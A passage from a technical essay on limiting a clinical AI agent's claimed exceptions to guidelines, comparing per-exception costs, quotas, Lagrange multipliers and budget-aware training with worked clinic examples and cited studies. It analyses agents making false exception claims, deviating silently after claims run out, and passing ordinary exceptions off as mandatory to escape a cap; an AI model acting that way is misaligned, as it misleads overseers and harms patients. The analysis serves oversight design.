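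Even 9.5% is not quite the base rate of justified deviation. The committee accepted some deviations, such as giving rehydration salts without a specific reason, only because they did no apparent harm, which isn't enough to justify them.

The estimate also depends heavily on who reviews the prescriptions. The pharmacologists considered 1.1% of them appropriate, and the clinicians about 10.7%. For example, the clinicians accepted azithromycin for upper respiratory infections as standard practice, while the pharmacologists objected that it isn't a first-choice antibiotic. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of prescriptions, but mainly because both rejected the great majority. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when reviewers always agree, was only 0.14.

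Reviewers' own incentives matter too. Taiwan's national health insurer pays doctors to check claims from hospitals and clinics and refuse payment for unnecessary care. In *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, Wang, Chien and colleagues (2022) gave 1,457 cases that anonymous reviewers had already judged to reviewers who had to sign their decisions. The anonymous reviewers had refused some payment in 33.6% of cases, and the reviewers who signed did so in 13.7%.

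Senior doctors then assessed the decisions in 695 of these cases and considered about 15% wrong under each system. Anonymous reviewers were more often too harsh (11.1% of cases) than too lenient (4.0%), while signed reviewers were more often too lenient (12.8%) than too harsh (2.6%). The senior doctors could also be wrong, but the difference is large enough that a developer should expect the measured base rate to depend on how exposed the reviewers feel.

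When justified deviations are rare, lenient errors distort the estimate more than harsh ones. Suppose the true base rate is 6%, and reviewers wrongly reject 10% of justified deviations and wrongly approve 5% of the rest. They will report a rate of 0.06 × 0.90 + 0.94 × 0.05, or 10.1%. A developer who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

base rate = (reported rate − wrongly approved share) / (1 − wrongly approved share − wrongly rejected share)

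With these numbers, (0.101 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives back 6%. The error rates are hard to know because measuring them requires a judge more reliable than the reviewers.

### Matching the claim rate to the base rate

The simplest way to use a base rate is to set the cost so that the agent claims exceptions at that rate. The clinic's base rate is 6%, so its developer would aim for 60 claims in the 1,000 decisions.

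The agent claims the exceptions it values most. It would make the 20 large and 20 medium justified deviations, then 20 false claims, because it values a false claim at 2 and a small justified deviation at 1. The true total would be 200 + 80 − 60 = 220, compared with 280 at a per-exception cost of 3.

This happens because total claims equal the justified deviations, minus those the agent suppresses, plus the false claims. Matching the rates therefore guarantees one false claim for every justified deviation the agent suppresses. That is a poor exchange in the clinic, where each false claim does 3 points of harm and each small deviation is worth 1.

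A wrong estimate of the base rate can even give a better result. If the developer borrowed the QOF's 4.5% and aimed for 45 claims, the agent would make 5 false claims and the total would be 265. If the developer borrowed the 10.0% for treatment targets, the agent would make 60 false claims and the total would be 100. From 40 claims up to 180, each extra claim is false and lowers the total for patients by 3 points. Below 40, each claim removed lowers it by at least 4. The best target depends on where the agent's judgement starts to fail, which can't be determined from the base rate alone.

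No fixed cost can produce 60 claims here, because the clinic's agent makes 180 claims when the cost is just below 2 and 40 when it is just above. An agent with some randomness would respond more smoothly to changes in the cost. If it follows the formula from the previous section, it makes 60 claims at a cost of about 2.86, for a true total of about 208. Its best true total is about 239, which it reaches with 39 claims at a cost near 3.6.

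### Charging the average distortion

A developer could instead estimate how much the agent overvalues its claims and charge it that amount. Let q be the justified share of claims when they are free, and d the gap between the perceived and true value of a false claim. If the agent judges justified deviations correctly, its average overvaluation is

c = (1 − q)·d

In the clinic, 60 of the 200 free claims are justified, so q is 0.3. A false claim appears to be worth 2 points but does 3 points of harm, so d is 5. The cost is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, which is within the range that gives the best total of 280.

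Economists use similar reasoning for taxes on activities that harm other people. If everyone's consumption did the same harm, the tax could equal that harm. In *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973), Peter Diamond studied a single tax on people whose consumption does different amounts of harm. He found that the best uniform tax is a weighted average of the harms, with more weight on the harm done by people whose consumption responds more to the tax.

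For exceptions, this means that the cost shouldn't depend on claims the agent would make at any realistic cost. The clinic's 20 large exceptions are claims of this kind, since each looks worth 10. Leaving them out gives 140 × 5 / 180, or about 3.9, which is still just inside the best range. The simple average worked here because few claims were of this kind.

It works much less well when false claims look more valuable to the agent. The table varies only that apparent value, keeping the same patients and the same 3 points of harm per false claim.

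| How the developer sets the limit | True total if a false claim looks worth 2 | If it looks worth 6 | If it looks worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 claims, to match the base rate | 220 | 80 | −180 |
| Average distortion as the cost | 280 (cost 3.5) | 200 (cost 6.3) | −420 (cost 10.5) |
| Best single cost | 280 | 200 | 0 |

In the last column, a cost of 10.5 deters every justified deviation and none of the false claims. Diamond's formula wouldn't prevent this, because it describes the effect of a small change in the tax near the best level and can't show whether a ban would be better. A developer using the average should check that false claims look less valuable to the agent than most justified deviations.

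The developer also has to measure q and d. In the clinic, any estimate of q between 0.2 and 0.6 puts the cost between 2 and 4, so a moderate error does no damage. A change in how reviewers work could cause a larger error. Suppose the clinic's reviewers correctly call 70% of claims false when they are anonymous, and then become more lenient in the same proportion as the Taiwanese reviewers who had to sign. They would then call only about 28% false, and the cost would fall to about 1.4. That is too low to deter any false claims, and the total would be −140.

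Measuring d is harder. Chakraborty and colleagues found a possible adverse drug reaction in 357 of the 563 prescriptions they considered unacceptable, but they didn't track what happened to the patients. A review like theirs can estimate the share of deviations that are justified, but it doesn't measure harm. To calculate d, a developer would need patient outcomes, or at least clinicians' estimates of harm on the same scale as the agent's reward.

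### Adjusting the cost until usage meets a target

A developer who can't calculate the cost directly can choose a target number of claims and search for the cost that produces it. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast way to do this for an agent that can ask a stronger model for help. The agent carried out simulated household tasks, such as finding an object that somebody may have moved. It earned 1 point for finishing a task and lost r points for each request, so r corresponds to the cost per exception.

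To collect data for the search, Min and colleagues ran the agent on training tasks and triggered help at random, with probabilities from 0 to 1. They counted how often each situation s led to each next situation s′, with and without help, and turned the counts into probabilities P. They also trained a model to predict the chance of success from each situation.

They then chose a trial value of r and calculated how many requests the agent should expect to make from each situation. If M(s) is that number, then

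with help now: M(s) = 1 + γ·Σ P_help(s′ | s)·M(s′)

without help now: M(s) = γ·Σ P_no help(s′ | s)·M(s′)

where Σ adds up over the possible next situations and γ is the discount factor. The agent asks for help when

r < Δp / ΔM

where Δp is the extra chance of success from asking and ΔM measures the extra help it will end up using. This is the threshold rule again, except that asking now can change how much help the agent needs later.

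The computer repeats these calculations until the numbers stop changing. M at the start of a task is then the expected number of requests at that r. The developer raises r if this number is above the target, or lowers it if the number is below, and runs the calculation again. Each run takes minutes and needs no new data. Once the expected number matches the target, a language model learns to copy the resulting decisions.

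With a middle value of r, the agent made 1.0 request for help per task on the harder tasks and succeeded on 62.5% of them. It succeeded on 30.0% with no help and 67.5% with help at every step, which took 7.8 requests per task. These success rates are rough because there were only 40 test tasks of each type.

The forecasts of usage were less accurate when r, the penalty for each request for help, was low. At the highest r, Min and colleagues predicted and observed 0.4 requests per task. At the lowest, they predicted 1.1 and observed 2.2. The forecasts were much worse when they trained the final model only on situations along the best path. On training tasks that led outside the recorded data, that model made 5.86 requests at the lowest r, against a forecast of 0.76. A clinical developer would therefore need data from a wide range of cases, including ones where the agent deviated at random.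 Collecting such data from real patients would be unethical, so it would have to come from simulated patients.

In the clinic, the same kind of search finds a cost that produces 40 claims. Starting with a range of 0 to 10, the developer tries a cost of 5 and gets 20 claims, then tries 2.5 and gets 40. With a target of 60, the search converges on a cost of 2 but never reaches the target, because claims jump from 40 to 180 there.

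### Letting training set the cost

Training can also adjust the cost as it goes. The developer states a limit on claims, and the procedure attaches a price to exceeding it, called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the price changes according to

c ← max(0, c + η·(claims − target))

where η controls the size of the step. The price rises when there are too many claims, falls when there are too few, and never goes below zero.

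Suppose the clinic updates its cost once a quarter, with a target of 40 claims and η at 0.01. In the first quarter the cost is 0 and the agent makes 200 claims, so the cost rises by 0.01 × 160 to 1.6. In the second quarter the agent makes 180 claims, so the cost rises by 0.01 × 140 to 3. At that cost the agent makes 40 claims, which meets the target, so the cost stays at 3.

With a target of 60, the cost settles into a seven-quarter cycle after the first few quarters. It falls from 3.0 to 2.0 over six quarters with 40 claims each, then reaches 1.8, where the agent makes 180 claims and the cost jumps back to 3.0. The average is exactly 60 claims a quarter, and the average true total is 220, the same as for matching the base rate directly. But all 140 false claims in each cycle fall in one quarter, which has a true total of −140. A developer who checked only the yearly average could easily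 miss this.

GPAgentBench-2K, the benchmark of general-practice consultations, includes a clinical test of multipliers. Chen and colleagues used two to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small and fairly old model. One applied to wrong decisions about whether to refer a patient, with a target of zero, and the other to spending on tests, with a target of $100 per consultation.

The model missed both targets by a wide margin. Average test spending went from $445 before training to $435, a change well within the margin of error, and ordinary training without multipliers reached $438. The share of necessary referrals that the model missed fell from 89.6% to 82.1%, while unnecessary referrals rose from 21.1% to 26.1%. The multiplier on test spending may have risen too slowly, or the model may not have been capable enough to find a cheaper way of working. Either way, a developer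 can't assume that training with a target will achieve it.

With an unattainable target of zero wrong decisions, the referral multiplier rises with any wrong decision and can never fall. Chen and colleagues capped it at 6 because a larger value would have made training unstable. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, it works like any other fixed penalty. An exception target far below the base rate could have a similar effect, with the cost rising until the agent claims almost no exceptions.

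The method also rescales the reward and each cost by how much it varies across several attempts at the same case, so a multiplier of 6 does not subtract 6 reward points. A developer would have to convert a multiplier from this kind of training before using it as a flat cost per exception.

### When the claim rate stops measuring need

All these methods rely on measurements that the cost itself changes. At a cost of 3, the clinic's agent makes 40 claims, all of them justified. A developer who took these claims as the full count of justified deviations would estimate the base rate at 4% instead of 6%, because the cost suppressed another 20.

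Recalculating the average distortion from current claims makes the cost alternate between 3.5 and zero. After a quarter at 3.5, every claim is justified, so q is 1 and the formula gives a cost of zero. All 140 false claims return the next quarter, q falls back to 0.3, and the cost goes back to 3.5. The true total alternates between 280 and −120, averaging 80.

Matching claims to an updated base rate causes a slower problem. If the agent with some randomness starts with the correct target of 60, reviewers would find about 39 of its 60 claims justified. If the developer makes 39 the next target and keeps updating it this way, the following targets are about 34, 31 and 29, and they continue to fall towards the 20 large exceptions. Every review is accurate, and each quarter's claims make the last target look too generous.

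Singh and colleagues describe a similar danger for software that learns from doctors' overrides. In their example, 35 of 50 primary-care doctors override a recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they aren't confident about prescribing it. Software that treated these overrides as evidence that the drug was a bad choice would stop recommending it. A cost per exception could lead to the opposite mistake, because a developer who saw few claimed exceptions might conclude that the guideline suits nearly everyone.

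The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of all decisions, including those where the agent complied. This takes a lot of work and finds few suppressed deviations. At a cost of 3, a sample of 400 of the clinic's decisions would contain about 8 of them. If reviewers wrongly favoured deviating in 5% of the cases where complying was right, they would also report about 19 that didn't exist.

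It may be more efficient to run the agent on simulated patients at two different costs and review only the claims that disappear at the higher one. Raising the clinic's cost from 1.5 to 3 removes only the 140 false claims, and reviewing even ten of them would show that the increase helps. Raising it from 3 to 5 removes the 20 medium justified deviations, and a review would show that the increase does harm. The developer can use these results to set the cost without estimating the base rate. The main weakness of this method is that simulated patients include only the kinds of exception their designers thought of.

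## How a fixed cap on exceptions works

To set a cost per exception, a developer needs a rough estimate of how much a false claim appears to be worth to the agent. A cap can work without that estimate. Suppose the invented clinic allows its agent 40 exception claims a quarter. A false claim looks worth 2 points to the agent, but it uses up a claim the agent could have made for a patient with a medium justified deviation, which looks worth 4. The agent loses 2 points by making the false claim, so it has a reason to be honest even if nobody checks its claims.

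A fixed cap stops discouraging false claims when the agent has no better use for the claims it is allowed. With a cap of 60 claims, as when the developer matched the cap to the base rate, 20 of the claims would be false.

### The clinic under a cap

For now, this example assumes that the agent knows all 1,000 decisions at the start of the quarter, although real patients arrive one at a time. The agent ranks the decisions by perceived gain and claims exceptions from the top of the list until it reaches the cap. A cap of 20 covers the large deviations, for a total true gain of 200. A cap of 40 also covers the medium ones, which raises the total to 280.

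If the patients and the agent's perceived gains stay the same, a price can do anything a cap can. For example, a cap of 40 and any price between 2 and 4 produce the same 40 claims. The two behave differently when the agent's perceived gains change after the developer has set the cap or price. Suppose follow-up tests become slower to order, so skipping one saves more effort and the perceived gain from a false claim rises from 2 to 3.5. A price of 3 no longer deters the 140 false claims, and the true total falls from 280 to −140. Under a cap of 40, the agent still ranks the medium deviations above the false claims, so the total stays at 280.

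| Limit | True total if a false claim looks worth 2 | If it looks worth 3.5 | If it looks worth 6 | If it looks worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 3 | 280 | −140 | −140 | −140 |
| Cap of 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 | −60 |
| Cap of 40 | 280 | 280 | 140 | −120 |
| Cap of 60 | 220 | 220 | 80 | −180 |
| No limit | −120 | −120 | −120 | −120 |

The agent's choices under a cap depend only on how it ranks the cases. If the developer doubled every reward but not the price, the agent would make all the false claims at a price of 3, while a cap would work as before. A cap also limits the damage when the ranking is wrong. Forty false claims can harm patients by at most 120 points, compared with 420 for all 140. But a cap can't correct a bad ranking. If false claims look worth 12 to the agent, it makes them first, and every cap above zero is worse than a ban.

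The *shadow price* of a cap is the value of one more permitted exception. At a cap of 20, the agent would use one more claim on a medium deviation, worth 4 points to both the agent and the patient. At a cap of 40, it would use one more on a false claim that looks worth 2 points to the agent but leaves the patient 3 points worse off. A developer who raised the cap until the agent could gain nothing from another claim would therefore set it too high.

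These totals assume that the agent doesn't deviate silently once its claims run out. If it loses an average of 2 points for a silent deviation, as in the earlier example, it would still deviate when doing so looks worth 3.5 points, and all 140 patients would be harmed despite the cap.

### Jackson and Sonnenschein's quota mechanism

The theory behind caps comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein 2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007) proves a general result about quotas on what people may report.

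In one of their examples, two voters choose between two options. Each prefers one option, either mildly or strongly, and the organiser wants to choose the option with more total support. If the organiser asks how strongly they feel, both will say "strongly", because they lose nothing by exaggerating. But if they vote on two questions and may claim a strong preference on only one, each does best to pick the question they care more about.

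The general mechanism links K copies of the same decision. Each person reports a preference for every copy, and the number of times they report a given preference v must be

K × P(v)

where P(v) is how often people really have that preference, rounded so that the count is a whole number. The organiser then makes each decision as if the reports were true. As K grows, the chance of a wrong decision on any one copy goes to zero. The organiser doesn't need to pay anyone or compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

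The proof has two parts. With many decisions, a person's actual preferences will occur in roughly the proportions the quota requires, so they rarely have to lie to meet it. They also can't gain by swapping reports between two decisions, because the organiser's rule already gives them the better outcome where it matters more.

Jackson and Sonnenschein credit Robert Townsend with an early special case, from 1982, that closely resembles an exception cap. A person with an uncertain income shares the risk with a partner who has a steady one. The person could claim a low income every month, but limiting the number of such claims makes the arrangement nearly efficient.

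The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- There is a finite set of possible preferences and decisions.
- Preferences are independent across people and across decisions.
- A person's total satisfaction is the sum over all the decisions.
- The organiser knows how often each preference occurs.
- Each person knows all K of their preferences before reporting any.

Some of these assumptions would fail in a clinic. Consecutive patients are alike during a flu season, the developer has only a rough estimate of the base rate, and the agent can't know in advance which patients will come next month.

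The result also concerns whether the agent reports its own preferences honestly. A clinical agent's preferences reflect the gains it perceives, so a cap at best reveals which deviations the agent values most. Patients benefit only if the agent ranks those deviations roughly correctly.

Finally, Jackson and Sonnenschein require the organiser's rule to be efficient for the people who report, meaning no other rule would make one of them better off on average without making another worse off. With a single agent, an efficient rule would give the agent whatever it wants, even when its claims are false. A developer needs a condition that also covers rules the agent would rather avoid.

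### Which rules a quota can enforce

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Quota Mechanisms*, use a condition of this kind, called cyclical monotonicity. Take several cases of different types and pass their decisions round in a circle, so that each case gets the decision meant for the next. The condition holds if no such exchange would raise the agent's total reward. If x(θ) is the decision that the designer wants for a case of type θ, and u is the agent's reward, then for any circle of J types

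u(x(θ₁), θ₁) + … + u(x(θ_J), θ_J) ≥ u(x(θ₂), θ₁) + … + u(x(θ₁), θ_J)

When the agent can only comply or deviate, the condition is simpler. Every justified deviation must look at least as valuable to the agent as every false claim. A single price separates justified deviations from false claims under essentially the same condition. Ball and Kattwinkel show more generally that, as the number of decisions grows, quotas can enforce exactly the rules that a designer could enforce on a single decision with payments. This explains why the best cap in the clinic gives the same total as the best price.

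The clinic does not quite meet this condition either, because the agent gains 1 point by moving an exception from a small justified deviation to a false claim. This is why a limit of 60 fails even though it exactly matches the base rate.

### How many errors to expect

Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem describes what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, and assumes that the designer knows the right frequencies. Ball and Kattwinkel ask how well a quota works when the number of patients is limited or the estimate of those frequencies is inaccurate. Their motivating example is a doctor inclined to overprescribe painkillers. A quota forces the doctor to choose which patients get opioids, but many of this doctor's patients may need them.

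Let m be the number of possible decisions, and let d be the gap between the quota and what the patients need, measured as the smallest share of decisions that would have to change for the two to match. If cyclical monotonicity holds, then

share of wrong decisions ≤ (m − 1)·d

For a single agent, this holds for any set of patients, whether or not their needs are independent. No other scheme without payments can offer a better general guarantee.

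Even a quota that matches the population will be slightly wrong for any particular group of patients. If K patients come from that population independently, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

(m − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K)

For a doctor who gives one of three drugs to each of 200 patients, this is 2.83 / 28.3, or 10%. Halving it takes four times as many patients.

The other source of error is a bad estimate, which adding patients doesn't fix. If the quota underestimates the need for one of the three drugs by 1 percentage point, d is 0.01. Ball and Kattwinkel find that fewer than 2% of patients then get the wrong drug, even when there are very many patients.

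An exception cap involves only two possible decisions in each case, so m − 1 is 1 and the guarantees are tighter. For 1,000 decisions, the expected error from chance variation is at most 1.6%, or 16 decisions, which is large relative to the clinic's 60 justified deviations. At a base rate of 6%, the typical error would be closer to 6 decisions, because rare needs vary less in absolute terms. Estimating the base rate 1 percentage point too low would matter more, because it would suppress 10 of the 60 justified deviations, even though 99% of all decisions would still be right. A developer should therefore measure errors as a share of justified deviations as well as of all decisions.

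### Cascades of lies

The factor m − 1 is there because one forced error can lead to others. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, give the shortest example. The agent must report each of three possible decisions, A, B and C, exactly once, but the correct decisions for its three cases are A, A and B.

In terms of drugs, one patient who needs A will have to get something else. Suppose C would do that patient 10 points of harm and B would do only 2, while C would do 3 points of harm to the patient who needs B. The doctor could make a single error by giving C to the patient who needs A, but does better to give that patient B and give C to the patient who needs B, because those two errors do 5 points of harm in total instead of 10.

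Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies". Jackson and Sonnenschein's original theorem stated that agents would lie as few times as the quota allowed. The 2022 comment corrects this: agents may lie up to m − 1 times as often as that minimum, but the share of decisions they lie about still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

With only two decisions, no cascade can occur, and the original theorem needs no correction. A developer could bring cascades back by setting separate quotas for different kinds of exception, such as skipped tests, changed doses and omitted drugs. An agent that had used up its quota for one kind might label a claim as another kind, and then have to mislabel another claim to make room. As the drug example shows, a cascade can be better for patients than a single error, but it would make the records of why the agent deviated much less reliable.

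### Unused exceptions

A quota in this theory fixes how often the agent must report each kind of case, whereas a cap only sets a maximum. If only 30 patients need an exception in a quarter, a cap of 60 would let the agent stop at 30, but a quota of 60 would force it to deviate for 30 others.

Whether the agent stops depends on how it values the remaining cases. An agent with perfect judgement would see nothing to gain after the last justified deviation, so any cap of 60 or more would give the clinic the full 300 points. The clinic's actual agent sees a gain in all 140 false claims, so it would use up any cap below 200. A generous cap is therefore safe only if the agent's judgement is so good that it hardly needs a cap.

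Ball and Kattwinkel also point out that with a single agent, the designer can apply the quota to decisions instead of reports, as a limit on opioid prescriptions does. A clinic could do the same by counting every deviation that its software detects, whether or not the agent claims an exception. The agent would then gain nothing by leaving a deviation unreported, unless the software missed it.

### Average limits and hard limits

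A cap of 40 exceptions a quarter can mean that the agent never makes more than 40 in a quarter, or that it averages no more than 40. The multiplier method, which adjusts a penalty per exception until the number of exceptions claimed meets a target, enforces only the average. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) explain the difference using two small decision problems in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*.

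In one example, an agent has a budget of 0.5 and chooses between two actions. The safe action always costs 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.5. The risky action earns 0.8 and costs either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Its average cost is 0.5, so an agent that only has to keep its average cost within budget would choose it for the higher reward. Under a hard limit, the agent gets no reward if it overspends, which happens half the time with the risky action. That lowers the risky action's average reward to 0.4, so the safe action is better.

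The clinic's adjusted cost had the same weakness. Claims met the target of 60 on average, but all the false ones came in one quarter in seven. A hard cap of 60 would have blocked most of the false claims.

An average limit can also require the agent to treat identical patients differently at random. If the limit is 30, the agent should claim all 20 large exceptions, which leaves 10 claims for the 20 medium ones. If those 20 patients look the same and the agent decides from the patient alone, it can meet the limit only by claiming for each of them with a probability of one half. The expected true total is 240. Because the limit applies only to the average, the agent also makes more than 30 claims in about 41% of quarters.

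A hard cap of 30 gives the same total and also leaves out 10 of the 20, so it is no fairer to patients. But the developer could state a rule for choosing among the 20, such as who has waited longest, instead of leaving it to chance. The underlying problem is that a limit of 30 splits this clinic's group of 20, which a cap of 40 would avoid.

### Why the agent needs to see what is left

In the other problem, the agent has a budget of 0.5 and must first take an action that has a 50% chance of using all of it and otherwise uses none. (The paper gives the higher amount as 1, which would already exceed the budget, but the example works with 0.5.) The agent then chooses between an action that earns 0.5 and uses no budget and one that earns 1 and uses 0.5.

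The right choice depends on whether any budget remains. An agent that can see the remaining budget takes the action that uses it when there is enough left and the other action when there isn't, for an average of 0.75. An agent that can't see the budget averages 0.5 whichever action it picks. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that the policy must consider both the situation and the remaining budget.

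Developers of clinical agents often treat each patient as a separate episode, with nothing carried over, but under a fixed cap the right choice can depend on how many exceptions are left. Suppose two patients remain in the quarter. An exception would gain 4 points for the current patient, and the next patient has an even chance of needing one worth 10 points or none at all. The agent should use an exception now if it has two left, but save it if it has only one, because the next patient's expected gain is 5 points. An agent that sees only the current patient's record can't make the right choice in both cases, because the record is the same.

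In general, let V(b) be the reward the agent can expect from the remaining patients with b claims left. It should claim an exception now if

g > V(b) − V(b − 1)

The right-hand side is the shadow price. This is the same threshold rule as before, but the threshold now depends on how many claims and patients are left. In this example, the threshold is 5 with one claim left and 0 with two. For exceptions, the remaining allowance is easy to add to the agent's input because each claim reduces it by exactly 1.

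An agent rewarded for each patient separately has no reason to save a claim for another patient, even if it can see its allowance. It would claim for the first 40 patients for whom it perceives any gain. If patients arrive in random order, about 28 of those claims would be false, and the true total would average −24 instead of 280. The developer has to train the agent on rewards that cover many patients, or subtract the shadow price from its reward each time it uses a claim.

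### Training agents to stay within a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared ways of teaching language-model agents to respect budgets in tasks outside medicine. They trained the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. The rest came from BabyAI, a simple text-based grid world. In AppWorld, the budget limited the agent's steps, its calls to the apps, or the amount of text it generated. Every turn, the agent saw its total budget and how much remained.

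Telling an agent its budget did not reliably keep it within that budget. Before this training, the larger model finished within its text budget in fewer than half of its attempts. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within that limit, and the smaller model completed 19%.

Lamb and colleagues then compared eleven training rewards, ten of which depended on the budget. They found which reward led to the most tasks completed within each budget and measured how far the others fell short. The table gives the average shortfall for eight of the rewards.

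| How training handles the budget | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Subtracts a penalty that adapts to how often the agent overspends, plus one for the amount | 2.92 |
| Gives no reward if the agent overspends | 3.33 |
| Charges for every unit from the start | 3.75 |
| Subtracts a penalty that rises smoothly with the amount overspent | 3.82 |
| Gives a reward of −1 if the agent overspends | 6.00 |
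| Subtracts only a penalty that adapts to how often it overspends | 7.46 |
| Stops the attempt when the budget runs out | 7.56 |
| Subtracts only a fixed-rate penalty for the amount overspent | 14.01 |

Most of these results come from a single training run per method, so the order of the top four means little. The larger gaps are more informative. Stopping the agent at the limit did worse than letting it continue and then giving it no reward. Lamb and colleagues suggest that an agent learns from what it does after exceeding the limit, which it can't do if stopped. A developer training a clinical agent on simulated patients could let it exceed the cap and withhold the reward, then block extra claims only when it treats real patients.

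Agents given a reward of −1 for overspending generally overspent least often when nothing stopped them. But they completed fewer tasks within budget than agents given no reward for overspending, possibly because they became hesitant near the limit. In a clinic, a hesitant agent would hold back deviations while it still had claims left. Since software can block claims over the cap, giving no reward seems better than giving −1.

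Penalizing every unit from the start is the closest of these methods to a per-exception cost, and it did nearly as well as the best method. So a per-unit penalty during training may be a reasonable way to teach an agent to stay within a cap. However, this penalty depended on the stated budget: each unit subtracted half a point divided by the budget, while completing the task earned 1 point.

The agents also learned to do more with each step. With a budget of 10 steps, three of the trained agents made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. An agent trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step, whatever its budget. Combining calls was good behaviour, and the instructions had recommended it. But a cap on exception claims would give an agent the same reason to put several deviations into one claim, so the developer should count each deviation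 separately.

The trained agents also handled budgets they hadn't seen in training and a different set of personal-assistant tasks. They still sometimes exceeded their budgets, and Lamb and colleagues say that a strict limit needs a cutoff. The main difference from an exception cap is that each budget covered a single task. The experiments show that agents can learn to use a visible allowance well within a task, but not whether an agent would save an exception for a future patient.

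### Exempting mandatory exceptions

Some exceptions should probably not count towards a cap. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such a cap on the questions that customer-service agents ask. They allowed one, two or three questions per conversation, but exempted exchanges that company policy requires, such as verifying a customer's identity. A separate language model decided which messages counted. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other. Agents did not have to use all their questions. Once an agent reached the cap, the system refused further questions and the agent carried on without them.

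Zhang and colleagues ran eight language models on 382 tasks involving shops, airlines, telephone companies and online shopping. Other language models played the customers, who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a cap, the agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation and scored 49.4 out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remains | Reduction in the burden on customers |
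|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 49% | 73% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 71% | 52% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 80% | 36% |

Each question adds one unit to the burden, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. The capped agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but these percentages understate the effect of the caps because agents that asked nothing already scored roughly 35. Counting all the routine decisions in which the agent follows the guideline anyway would similarly understate the effect of a cap on exceptions. In the clinic, a cap of 20 leaves 980 of the 1,000 decisions following the guideline but loses a third of the possible benefit from exceptions.

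Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. Caps reduced it more and also raised the average quality of the questions, which an AI judge scored at 69.4 out of 100 with a cap and 63.5 without one. The theory predicts this improvement if agents save their limited questions for where they are most useful. But the first questions in a conversation may be better than later ones, in which case a cap would raise the average even if agents chose no more carefully.

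Reviewing each question before it counted against the allowance also helped, provided the reviewer had a record of the customer's earlier answers. This review reduced the burden by a further 13% but lost 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had rated worst and only 5% of those it had rated best. Without the record, the review removed good and bad questions alike. A clinic that added a review step to its cap would similarly need to give the reviewer the patient's history as well as the agent's reason for the claim.

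The best cap also varied by model. If each unit of burden is worth 3 points, three of the eight models did best with a cap of two or three questions, and the other five with a cap of one. On telephone-company tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A developer who replaces the model behind a clinical agent should therefore expect to set the cap again.

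Exceptions that software can verify, such as a recorded allergy, are the obvious ones to exempt from the cap. If the clinic's 20 large exceptions were all of this kind, the developer could exempt them and cap the rest at 20, for the same total of 280. Then an unusually large number of allergic patients would not use up the claims that other patients need.

An exemption also gives the agent a reason to present an ordinary exception as a mandatory one. If 9% of the clinic's 140 false claims passed as mandatory, about 13 would be exempt from the cap, and the total would fall to about 242. Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't show how likely this is, because they didn't train their agents against the model that decided which questions counted. A clinical agent trained on its reward could learn which descriptions earn an exemption. The exemption should therefore depend on entries in the patient's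 record that the agent can't write itself.

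## Differences in case mix between clinics

A cap of 40 suits the invented clinic because its patients need exactly 40 large and medium exceptions a quarter. Suppose the developer installs the same agent in two other clinics. A referral clinic, which takes difficult cases from other doctors, has twice as many justified deviations of each size, 120 in all. A clinic with a healthy population has half as many, 30. Both still make 1,000 decisions a quarter, with the same 140 tempting false claims.

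| Limit | Referral clinic (120 justified) | Original clinic (60) | Healthy population (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 180 | −120 | −270 |
| Price of 3 | 560 | 280 | 140 |
| Cap of 20 | 200 | 200 | 140 |
| Cap of 40 | 400 | 280 | 80 |
| Cap of 80 | 560 | 160 | −40 |

With a per-exception cost of 3, the agent makes 80 claims at the referral clinic and 20 at the healthy one, all of them justified. A cap of 40 blocks 40 medium exceptions at the referral clinic. At the healthy clinic, it leaves room for 20 extra claims, which the agent uses to make false ones. The best single cap for the two clinics combined is 80, which gives 520 points, compared with 700 for the per-exception cost. Under that cap, the healthy clinic's patients would still be worse off than under a ban on exceptions.

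### Patients whom guidelines fit least

Real clinics probably do differ this much, because most guidelines are written for one disease and fit some patients far worse than others. *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 guidelines from NICE, the body that writes national guidance for England. Only 11 explicitly mentioned patients with multiple long-term conditions, and none had a section on adapting care for them. The guidelines covered 7% of the 3,859 possible pairings of a guideline's disease with a condition in a different part of the body. The paper gives the example of a pacemaker, which may be right for a severe heart-rhythm problem but less so if the patient also has advanced cancer and not long to live.

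Following several guidelines at once can also be dangerous. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) checked the drugs in NICE's diabetes guideline against those in guidelines for 11 other common conditions. It found 133 potentially serious interactions, of which the diabetes guideline mentioned two. "Potentially serious" refers to the severity of the harm, not its likelihood. Software can look up most of these interactions.

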